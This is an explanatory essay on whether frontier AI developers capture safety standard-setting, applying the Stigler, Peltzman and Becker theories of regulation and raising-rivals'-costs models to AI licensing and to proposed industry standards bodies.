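# Regulatory capture by frontier AI developers of safety standard-setting

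## What is regulatory capture, and who sets safety standards for frontier AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence shifts rules, or their enforcement, towards its own interests and away from the public's. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. Critics now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies sell the systems that governments want to make safe. They also design many of the tests for those systems, advise the officials who write the rules, and have begun to plan their own standards body.

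In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent testing before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Investors expected both companies to list on the stock market, so it is easy to be suspicious of their motives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. That can be true even if the company was also preparing to list, and neither fact settles whether regulatory capture has occurred.

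### Influence and harm

People who allege regulatory capture claim both that firms changed a rule and that the changed rule serves the public worse than the one that would otherwise exist. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a company's lobbying may improve a clumsy draft, or officials may write a bad rule without any industry influence because they misread the problem.

Regulatory capture is sometimes defined broadly, as any process by which special interests affect state intervention (Dal Bó, *Regulatory Capture*, 2006, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). By that definition, a company engineer who corrects an error in a draft testing protocol has taken part in capture, which makes the term much weaker as a criticism. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss define it more narrowly: an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently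 or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should state a rebuttable model of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

Few accusations of regulatory capture come with proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would eventually adopt the railroads' views. Writers have cited his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. A century later, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms that had paid to meet federal limits on cotton dust no longer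 asked for changes to those limits. He thought this was because the same capital costs would keep out new competitors. He may have been right, but inertia, the many veto points in American politics, or public support for the limits could also explain why they stayed the same.

The airline case is probably the best American example of regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. Carpenter and Moss say this case comes closest to a full demonstration of capture, but they find proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy "elusive".

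Inferring capture from who gains is unreliable for any regulation. Every regulation redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that heavy rules would burden new companies, that Anthropic is an established one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules. The burden on newcomers deserves investigation, but it would be just as heavy if a legislature had devised the rules on its own, so the burden alone does not show capture.

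Motives are mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thinks many in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. A developer that believes in a strict rule and also profits from it would probably not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of intent. Intent matters for blame, but a harmful rule does the public as much damage when the developer backing it is sincere, so a judgment about welfare has to look at the rule's effect.

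Capture can happen without bribery. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, concludes that in established democracies the danger usually comes from social processes that bias regulators' beliefs, such as closeness to the industry and shared networks. In frontier AI, policymakers also depend on outside expertise. Those who recognise their own ignorance ask people who know, and *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the dominant technology companies supplying the knowledge have a stake in the answer.

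Capture can also make regulation either stricter or weaker. Earlier scholars worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler's 1971 article with making the idea famous. Stigler held that industries acquire regulation mainly for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, fear this second danger in AI, in the form of a federal law that requires some basic disclosure from developers and forbids the states to require more. They point to Washington state, where many advocates wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, but the law that passed with Microsoft's support provided for optional audits.

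### Welfare, costs and information

Economists compare rules by their effect on welfare, which here means consumer surplus plus firms' profits minus expected harm to everyone else. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond the price. Someone who would pay $100 a month for an AI model but pays $20 gains $80. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack counts as $100 million a year.

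That harm is largely an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, a hospital may lose its records to an attacker who used a model the hospital never bought. Because the developer does not pay for the hospital's loss, it will tend to spend too little on preventing it, which is the usual economic argument for a safety rule. A rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business, such as the extra a developer can charge when a licensing rule keeps its only close rival off the market.

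The cost of complying with a rule can be fixed or marginal. An outside audit is a fixed cost if it costs $10 million whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Screening each query for signs of weapons work is a marginal cost, because the total cost grows with use.

Information can also be hard or soft. Hard information is evidence that a firm can hide but not forge, such as a test log that an outside laboratory recorded and signed. Soft information is a claim nobody can check, such as an executive's assurance that the safety team would have spoken up if something were wrong.

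### Compared with what?

Whether influence has done harm depends on what would have happened without it. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, show how much the answer changes with the alternative we assume.

| Rule | Consumer surplus | Profits | Expected harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 500 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Rule by a poorly informed regulator | 430 | 240 | 220 | 450 |
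| Rule that leading developers shaped | 420 | 320 | 200 | 540 |
| Ideal rule | 480 | 270 | 150 | 600 |

A critic who compares the developers' rule with the ideal finds welfare 60 lower and profits 50 higher, and calls it capture. A defender who compares it with no rule finds a gain of 140. Both calculations are correct. But if the realistic alternative was a regulator working alone with poor information, the developers' influence raised welfare by 90, even though it also raised their profits. If the regulator had instead hired good staff and could have written a rule worth 580, the same influence lowered welfare by 40.

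Carpenter and Moss use the no-rule baseline to grade how bad capture is once someone has shown it. Capture is weak if special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it outright. In the example with the well-staffed regulator, capture is weak because it leaves the public with 540 instead of 580, while abolishing the rule would leave it with 400. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) makes a related point about Stigler's legacy, that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

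The total doesn't show who gets what. Without profits, the developers' rule (420 minus 200) scores only 10 higher than the poorly informed regulator's (430 minus 220), so someone who cares about consumers and bystanders but not shareholders would see little difference between the two.

Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can read the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, and call it capture when special interests pull policy away from what those statutes intended. This test is harder to apply to frontier AI than to an established industry, because far fewer statutes cover it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US legislation as largely stalled, but expects this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Until Congress legislates, anyone who alleges capture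 of federal safety rules has to argue both what the public interest is and that the rules depart from it.

### Where the standards are made

No single authority sets safety standards for frontier AI. As of December 2026, the standards come from several sources, most of which have little power to make developers follow them.

The most detailed safety standards are the developers' own frameworks. In these published documents, a company names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it promises to have in place before proceeding with a model that has them. The company can rewrite its framework and make new commitments at will. For example, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its makers'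 intentions).

Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models and develop testing methods. They rely largely on developers agreeing to give them access.

State laws cover some of what federal law does not. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

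The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, among other duties. Independent experts, with contributions from developers and others, drafted a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the Act still applies to them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body in the summer of 2026, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three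 would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

Governments and companies have also signed joint pledges. Six companies have joined a White House accord. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Six countries and ten AI companies have backed a "Paris call" that commits them to common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is not yet clear how the call would be enforced.

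A standard from any of these sources can set which tests models must undergo, who may run them, and what result permits release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Hassabis's plan, which covers all three. The new body would test models for cyberattack, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. It would use developers' money, and independent experts would hold the majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, once the procedure had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass to reach the American market. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with statutory power to block unsafe models. According to Mynavi News, his later proposals would have the government or third parties it has licensed do the testing, and would let the authorities stop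 training and internal use as well as release.

The White House accord requires much less. A company must hire an auditor, but none of the milestones that The Standard lists makes release depend on the auditor's findings. Demanding tests may therefore change very little if the company picks the tester or if failure has no consequence. Even a modest test, however, can shut a company out of the market if only one body may administer it and that body answers to the company's rivals.

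### Two claims about the leading developers

One argument for letting leading developers shape safety standards is that they know things regulators don't. A developer that has trained a dangerous model has seen which safeguards failed and what the tests cost, which a ministry could not easily learn alone in the weeks before a release. A regulator without that knowledge will forbid harmless things and miss harmful ones. A firm that can already meet a strict standard cheaply also has less reason to lobby for a lax one, and may be the only powerful company arguing for strictness. The firm's profit from the result is no objection as long as the public gains too. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) points to scholarship that takes this more hopeful view of industry influence.

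Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a mechanism he calls the "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic publishes a safety technique or adopts a cautious practice, and recruits choose the company for that reason. They tell the employers they turned down, who then copy it. He says the effect is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one, but concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring and his judgment that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

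The opposing claim is that leading developers use safety rules to keep their position. The strongest version of this claim does not assume bad intent. Townhall argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot. A $10 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a developer with $1 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $20 million. The large company may not achieve the same level of safety at lower cost, but simply spread the same cost over more customers. It also has a pressing reason to want such rules, because a slow approval process could protect a lead that competition would otherwise erode. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed American models by just over four months.

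Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is wary of a central AI regulator, but observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, although his rules would still cover any open model at the frontier. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a small rival. Mynavi News reports that in November Amodei proposed keeping existing civil liability even for companies that comply with the new rules, and letting states regulate more strictly than the federal government in many areas. These are published proposals, and a company can still lobby for something different.

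Under both claims, a strict rule may burden the leaders less than their rivals. The claims differ on whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify the competition it removes. To settle that, a regulator would need to know how much each safeguard costs an efficient newcomer and how much it reduces the risk. The companies proposing the rules hold much of the evidence on both points.

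## Who gains from regulation, according to Stigler, Peltzman and Becker?

Three economists associated with the University of Chicago, George Stigler, Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, treated regulation as something that interest groups seek and politicians supply, without assuming that governments set out to serve the public. Stigler thought the regulated industry usually gains most. Peltzman thought politicians divide the gains among several groups, and Becker thought competition between groups discourages the most wasteful rules. When a leading developer supports licensing, which forbids anyone to develop or release a model without official approval, we should be suspicious if Stigler is right, but less worried if Becker is.

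In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies had lowered prices for consumers, and according to ProMarket they found none. This led Stigler to ask why regulation existed, and why it lasted, if it did not achieve its purpose.

### What an industry wants from the state

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. A government can tax people and forbid them to trade. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power.

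The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies up to 1968. But a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, so an established industry will often prefer limits on entry. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. In trucking, firms filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

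An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product and encourage complements, the things people use with it. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Finally, an industry may want officials to fix prices, because a large group of firms struggles to stop its members from undercutting one another. Stigler thought price-fixing would fail for products such as used cars, where every unit differs in quality and price.

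In AI, a government grant for computing power would be a subsidy, and licensing would control entry. Restrictions on open-weight models would hold back a substitute, and public spending on power lines would help a complement. Price-fixing looks the least likely of Stigler's four policies because models differ so much and change so often. By his reasoning, the leading developers should want licensing more than grants, since rivals could claim the grants too.

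### Why a few large stakes beat many small ones

An industry that wants a licensing rule still has to get it from politicians, who need votes and money. Such a rule can have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Suppose it keeps out new AI companies without making any model safer. It costs 100 million subscribers an average of $4 a year each, or $400 million in total, and adds $300 million to the profits of three developers. The subscribers have far more votes and lose more than the developers gain, but a subscriber who spent an hour studying the bill would probably give up more than $4 worth of time. Each developer stands to gain $100 million and can easily pay for lawyers and lobbyists.

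Elections do little to stop industries from winning favourable regulation. Voters choose rarely and have to accept or reject a whole package of policies, whereas shoppers can choose one product at a time. Stigler argued that if a representative refused favours to ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone more obliging. Few voters would notice the refusals or reward them.

Large groups are also harder to organise. If a consumer campaign defeats the licensing rule, every subscriber saves $4 whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Three companies can more easily see which of them isn't paying. Stigler therefore guessed that concentrated industries would spend more on seeking legislation, but he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

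Stigler did not think that industries get everything they ask for. Regulatory procedure is slow and expensive, and politicians let outsiders into the bargaining. Small firms also do better in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest 3.8%. A politician might exempt AI start-ups from a licence for similar reasons, even if the leading developers had asked for the licence. The exemption for start-ups in Demis Hassabis's proposal is therefore weak evidence against Stigler.

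### Trucks and barbers

By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler asked whether the limits followed the interests of farmers, who used trucks, and of railways, which lost business to them, mostly on short journeys. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where there were more trucks per 1,000 farm people, where the average railway haul was longer and where a larger share of highways had a good surface. All three relationships were statistically significant and in the direction he expected.

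The railways' influence was clear in the load limits for trucks in Texas and Louisiana. A truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000.

This is good evidence that economic interests shaped the rules, but it was the railways that gained, by using the law against the regulated industry, trucking. Better roads can also bear heavier trucks, which is a public-interest reason for a higher limit. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Daniel Carpenter's work, add that thinly populated states may have both longer railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Stigler's figures cannot separate that explanation from the railways' influence.

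Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing is weaker. He recorded the year in which each state first licensed occupations such as barbers, embalmers and architects. He expected larger occupations to win licences sooner because they had more votes, and urban ones because their members could organise more easily. The nine statistically significant results all matched his predictions, but more than half of his results were not significant, and many of those contradicted them. When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration was clearly linked to early licensing, but size was not. Some of the data also came too late to be much use. He measured the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

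Stigler also compared licensed occupations with unlicensed ones. Members of the licensed occupations earned more and were less often employed by businesses, which would have had reason to oppose licensing. He said this gave his theory only "a modicum" of support. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states may have licensed the occupations in which the public most needed protection from bad practitioners. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

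Stigler's theory is hard to disprove, partly because he later advised scholars to infer a law's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter argues in ProMarket that this inference is a logical mistake. A neutral regulator may approve an established firm's products faster because it has more data about that firm, and Carpenter and his colleagues found that this explains American drug approvals better than Stigler's theory does. So if OpenAI received a licence faster than a newcomer, that alone would not show capture.

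Stigler accepted that his theory would fail if a group with larger benefits and lower political costs lost to one with smaller benefits and higher costs. In AI, an expensive licensing law that passed despite the united opposition of the leading developers would count against the theory. So would a licence that newcomers obtained as easily as the leaders once both had met the same safety standard. Stigler allowed for exceptions, so it would take a series of such cases to refute the theory.

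### Why politicians share the gains

Stigler described regulation as close to an auction in which one group wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman modeled this mathematically in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) and found that a politician would rarely want a single winner.

In his model a regulator sets the price of a product and controls entry, and wants as much political support as possible. Support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. It falls when the price rises, because buyers object, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). The regulator therefore chooses the price that makes M(p, f(p)) as large as possible, which requires

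M_p + M_π × f_p = 0, or M_π = −M_p / f_p.

Here M_p is the change in support when the price rises by a dollar and profit stays the same, and M_π is the change when profit rises by a dollar and the price stays the same. The term f_p is the extra profit from a one-dollar price rise. Under this condition, the last dollar of profit wins exactly as much support as a price cut that costs the industry a dollar.

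M_p is negative and M_π is positive, so f_p has to be positive. But f_p is zero at the monopoly price, where a further rise adds nothing to profit, so the regulator must stop below that price. A small cut from the monopoly price costs the industry almost nothing and easily gains support from buyers. At the competitive price, where the industry makes no profit beyond its normal return, a small increase can win the industry's support while annoying buyers only a little.

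Suppose, for example, that each unit costs $20 to make and buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, so profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Let support be profit minus half the square of the price, so that buyers mind each further increase more than the last.

| Price | Profit | Support lost through the price | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competitive) | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 30 | 700 | 450 | 250 |
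| 40 (regulator's choice) | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 1,800 | −200 |

Raising the price from $40 to $41 would add about $40 to profit. That would win the regulator 40 units of support but lose 40 from buyers, so the regulator has no reason to change the price. At $40, the industry gets three-quarters of the monopoly profit, and buyers pay twice the competitive price but a third less than a monopolist would charge.

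The upper limit holds for any numbers as long as buyers object at all, but the lower limit depends on how much weight each side carries. If buyers in this example objected four times as strongly, the best price would be 20 and the industry would get nothing.

The same reasoning applies within each group, so a regulator can gain by favouring some customers at the expense of others. Peltzman tested this on airline fares. Long flights cost less per mile to operate than short ones. A regulator seeking support would spread part of that saving among all passengers, so the margin between fares and costs would grow with distance. A profit-seeking cartel would also increase the margin with distance, but only up to about 600 miles, beyond which cars and trains were no longer serious competitors. On 29 routes in 1968, the margin kept rising at the same rate beyond 600 miles, which fits the political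 explanation better.

Peltzman also expected consumers to receive a larger share as an industry grew, because there would be more to divide. He saw a hint of this in Stigler and Friedland's estimates for electricity, in which regulation had no effect on rates in 1912 but lowered them about 10% by 1937.

Peltzman's model suggests that AI regulation would be a licence with concessions to other groups. The leading developers might get some protection from new rivals, while start-ups got exemptions and schools got cheap access. A law would count against the model if it gave the leading developers everything a private cartel would choose, even though their customers understood and resented it, or if it gave producers nothing when their political support was valuable.

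The model is less useful for predicting when regulation will arrive. Peltzman thought fast-growing industries attract regulators because there is more to hand out. He also thought an oligopoly, a market with a few firms, attracts them less when its price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. Frontier AI is growing fast and has few leading firms, so either early or late regulation could be consistent with the model.

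Safety is also missing from M(p, π). We could add expected harm as a third term, but a politician would then reduce harm only as far as somebody would reward them for it. The risk of a kind of cyberattack that has never happened may affect very few votes, however large the expected harm.

### Why waste provokes resistance

Becker looked more closely at the losers. A transfer from one group to another usually destroys some value, which economists call deadweight loss. In the licensing example, subscribers lose $400 million and developers gain $300 million, so the deadweight loss is $100 million.

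In Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), the favoured group and those who pay both spend effort on political pressure, and the outcome depends on how much pressure each produces. When deadweight loss rises, those who pay lose more for each dollar the favoured group receives, so they resist harder. The favoured group also receives less for each dollar taken from them, so it has less reason to exert pressure.

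Suppose the developers redesign their licence so that they still gain $300 million but subscribers lose only $310 million. Subscribers would then sensibly spend at most $310 million to stop the licence, down from $400 million, so the developers have a selfish reason to propose the less wasteful version.

The argument is stronger still for a rule that does some good. Suppose a test would cost three developers a combined $30 million a year and prevent cyberattacks with an expected harm of $100 million a year. The potential victims should be willing to push harder for the test than the developers push against it. If both sides are equally good at applying pressure, the test should be adopted. Becker could thus use one model to explain why governments sometimes correct market failures and sometimes favour the powerful. This is the best theoretical case that industry influence can be benign, because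 bad rules meet more opposition than good ones even if nobody in the model cares about the public.

A less wasteful rule can still be unfair. In the redesigned licence, subscribers pay $310 million for no extra safety. Low waste can also make a transfer larger, because people resist it less. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that between 1973 and 1990 countries with broad, fairly flat taxes, which waste less, tended to have larger governments. An efficient licence might similarly protect the leading developers for longer than a wasteful one. Lobbying also uses up resources, even when the two sides cancel each other out.

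The evidence for Becker's mechanism is mixed. *Do Interest Groups Compete?* (2003) examines pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, as Becker assumed. But their pressure did not vary with how intense the opposing side's pressure was, so the results do not support the idea that groups compete strategically. *Investing in Influence* presents a less hopeful model, in which persuasive lobbying consistently moves policy away from what the majority wants.

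### People who cannot organise

Becker's reassuring result depends on the losers being able to fight back, and future victims of an AI accident mostly can't. Nobody knows which hospital or bank an attacker will hit, and some of the people at risk can't vote where the rule is made because they are children or live in other countries. If we spread the expected damage of $100 million a year over 100 million people, each has $1 a year at stake. The three developers already know who they are, and the test would cost each of them $10 million.

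Suppose that, for these reasons, a dollar at stake for the victims produces only a tenth as much pressure as a dollar at stake for the developers. The victims' $100 million then counts for $10 million against the developers' $30 million. The test is not adopted, although it would have raised welfare by $70 million a year.

People who would benefit from a new AI system may be just as badly represented. If a delayed model would have helped discover a drug that saved a patient's life, that patient will never know to complain. Andrei Shleifer gives a similar example in ProMarket. When American regulators paused a Covid vaccine in 2021, they risked severe blame if a few more people died from the vaccine, but none if thousands more caught the disease. So a licence could be too strict or too lax, depending on which unorganised group regulators ignore.

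Other groups can sometimes represent the missing ones. Insurers, hospitals and banks have a reason to lobby because they would pay for many accidents, and campaigners may speak for people who have no organisation. Richard Epstein argues in ProMarket that websites have made organising much easier, and that industry loses political fights far more often than Stigler supposed. This makes Becker's assumption more plausible than it was in 1983. But insurers have little reason to lobby about catastrophes that their policies exclude, and campaigners are unelected.

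If Becker is right about AI licensing, a cheaper test should gradually replace an expensive one that prevents the same harm, because customers and start-ups will object to the needless cost. We would have reason to doubt him if a wasteful licence survived for years even though large business customers understood the cost, had organised against it and could point to a cheaper alternative. If the losers had never organised, the licence's survival would not count against him, because his prediction assumes that they do.

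### Deregulation and safety rules

The deregulation of the 1970s and early 1980s is hard to explain with Stigler's theory, because industries that had acquired rules and profited from them should have been able to keep them. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had removed many of the controls on entry and prices in airlines, trucking and other industries, including some he had used as examples. Susan Dudley writes in ProMarket that deregulation in four large sectors brought efficiency gains equivalent to 7–9% of GDP, most of which went to consumers.

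McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes an explanation by political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. They accept that industry had captured the agencies, but argue that politicians used public hearings to expose how the agencies protected it. Economists supplied the analysis, and reformers such as Alfred Kahn took over the agencies from within. On this account, ideas and publicity can sometimes defeat a concentrated interest.

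Peltzman had seen a sign of the change in his own data. By 1974 the pattern he had found in airline fares had almost disappeared, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had begun to base fares on costs. He admitted that his model could not explain this shift.

Peltzman returned to the problem in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989). Self-interest can in principle explain the end of regulation as well as its beginning, since firms will not fight for rules they no longer profit from. The railways fit this explanation well. By the early 1970s, the profits once created by regulated prices were gone, and the Penn Central, the largest railway by revenue, was bankrupt.

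Trucking is harder to explain, because truckers and their union still had a lot to lose from deregulation. Peltzman recalls in ProMarket that he worked on a transport reform plan in the Nixon administration in 1970–71. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the officials that truckers and union members in nearly every district were lobbying against it, and the plan failed. In 1975 Ford, now president, asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. Congress enacted everything on the earlier agenda within five years. Peltzman thinks inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, while the government's losses on the nationalised Penn Central had made the old system expensive to keep.

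Peltzman now concludes that Stigler's theory is much better at explaining how regulation operates than why it begins or ends. Industries often fight new rules and then play a large part in running them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) also quotes him as saying that capture seems to fit trucking and occupational licences, but that the health, safety and environmental rules of the 1970s are harder to explain this way. Carpenter makes the same point about medicines. The drug companies that stood to gain most from the American laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both hard.

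An AI licence would fall into both categories, because it would aim at safety and control entry. If Peltzman's later view is right, developers' statements about a licensing bill are a poor guide to who will eventually gain from it. Even a company that opposed the law would have good reason to send its engineers to the committees that write the tests, and few outsiders would have the time or knowledge to argue with them. His view would look doubtful if, some years after the law passed, developers' objections had changed the tests and exemptions no more often than equally well-supported objections from others.

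## When do efficient firms want stricter rules, and does society gain?

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. In 2009 the US Congress debated whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. According to ProMarket, the loudest supporter was Philip Morris, the industry leader and maker of Marlboro. Smaller cigarette makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The bill made every cigarette company pay for testing and reporting, but Philip Morris could spread those costs over far more cigarettes than its rivals.

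Economists call supporting stricter rules to burden competitors "raising rivals' costs". Stigler expected industries to ask the state to control entry. A costly rule can keep newcomers out without banning them, and it can also weaken established competitors. Society may still gain if the firms that leave are inefficient, meaning they produce at higher cost than their rivals.

### Why higher costs can mean higher profits

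*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts the strategy in its title with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices to drive competitors out. A predator loses money now and hopes to recover it once its rivals have gone. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because the rivals sell less and the price goes up. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) argues that the strategy is also more credible than predatory pricing and can work even if the rivals stay in business. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak) traces one of the earliest examples to the economist Oliver Williamson, who in 1968 drew on a case against an American mining firm to explain why a company might agree to higher wages to burden its competitors.

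Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to government rules. They divided an industry into two groups of firms and worked out when a rule that raises costs would benefit one group. A group gains if the market price rises by more than its average cost does. The price depends on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The ideal rule for a group therefore adds a lot to the industry's marginal costs and little to the group's own average cost.

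If both groups can expand or cut production equally easily, the price rises by

ΔMC / (1 + e_D / e_S).

Here ΔMC is the average increase in marginal cost, weighted by market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by e_D percent and firms increase their output by e_S percent.

Suppose the favoured group has 60% of the market, and the rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit it makes and $6 to the cost of each unit its rivals make. The average increase, weighted by market share, is $3, so ΔMC is $3. If e_D is 0.5 and e_S is 1, the price rises by $2, so the favoured group gains about $1 a unit and its rivals lose about $4. If buyers can easily switch to something else, so that e_D is 5, the price rises by only 50 cents and both groups lose. An AI developer whose customers could switch to a free open-weight model would therefore have little to gain from a rule that exempted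 such models.

Blocking newcomers usually costs a firm less than burdening established rivals. A rival that has already built its plant earns more than its running costs, and will spend heavily to defeat a rule that threatens this income. A company that has not yet entered the market has less to lose. But a newcomer's output lowers the price just as much as an established rival's, so Salop and colleagues called keeping newcomers out the "better buy".

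Which rule a group prefers also depends on how much it must spend to win. Suppose one rule would bring the group 100 and cost its rivals 80, while another would bring it 90 and cost them 50. If the group only has to threaten to outspend its rivals, it prefers the first rule. If it has to spend as much as they stand to lose, it prefers the second, which leaves it with 40 instead of 20. When a group must pay this amount and can propose any rule it likes, it chooses the one that maximises the profits of the whole industry, as a cartel would. This result is much less reassuring than Becker's account of competing pressure groups, because Salop and colleagues assume that consumers cannot organise well enough to take part.

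Their analysis also provides a partial test for accusations of capture. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and the market price, we can reject the claim that firms wanted it for that reason. If it could, the accusation may be true, but the rule may also correct a market failure.

### Why large firms may welcome fixed costs

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) showed how a rule can divide an industry by firm size even if it costs every firm the same amount. In the model, many firms sell slightly different products, and a few are much more productive than the rest. Each firm must pay a fixed cost to be in the market, and those that cannot cover it leave.

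If the fixed cost is the same for everyone, we can write a firm's profit as

π = f × [(φ/φ\*)^(σ−1) − 1].

Here f is the fixed cost, φ is the firm's productivity and φ\* is the productivity of the weakest surviving firm, which just breaks even. The number σ is larger when buyers switch more readily between products.

A rule that raises f has two effects. Every firm pays more, but the weakest firms also leave, and their customers move to the survivors. The second effect is larger for productive firms because they attract more of those customers. A firm gains from a small increase in the fixed cost if

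φ/φ\* > [κ/(κ−σ+1)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where κ is larger when firms are more alike.

For illustration, let σ be 3 and κ be 4. A firm then gains if it is at least 1.41 times as productive as the weakest survivor, which in this model means at least twice the sales. A quarter of the surviving firms meet this condition. The table shows what happens if a rule raises the fixed cost from 100 to 110.

| Firm's sales before the rule, compared with the weakest survivor's | Profit before | Profit after |
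|---|---|---|
| 1.02 times | 2 | leaves the market |
| 1.5 times | 50 | 47 |
| 2 times | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times | 900 | 939 |

For the largest firm in the table, new customers bring in about 49 and compliance takes 10.

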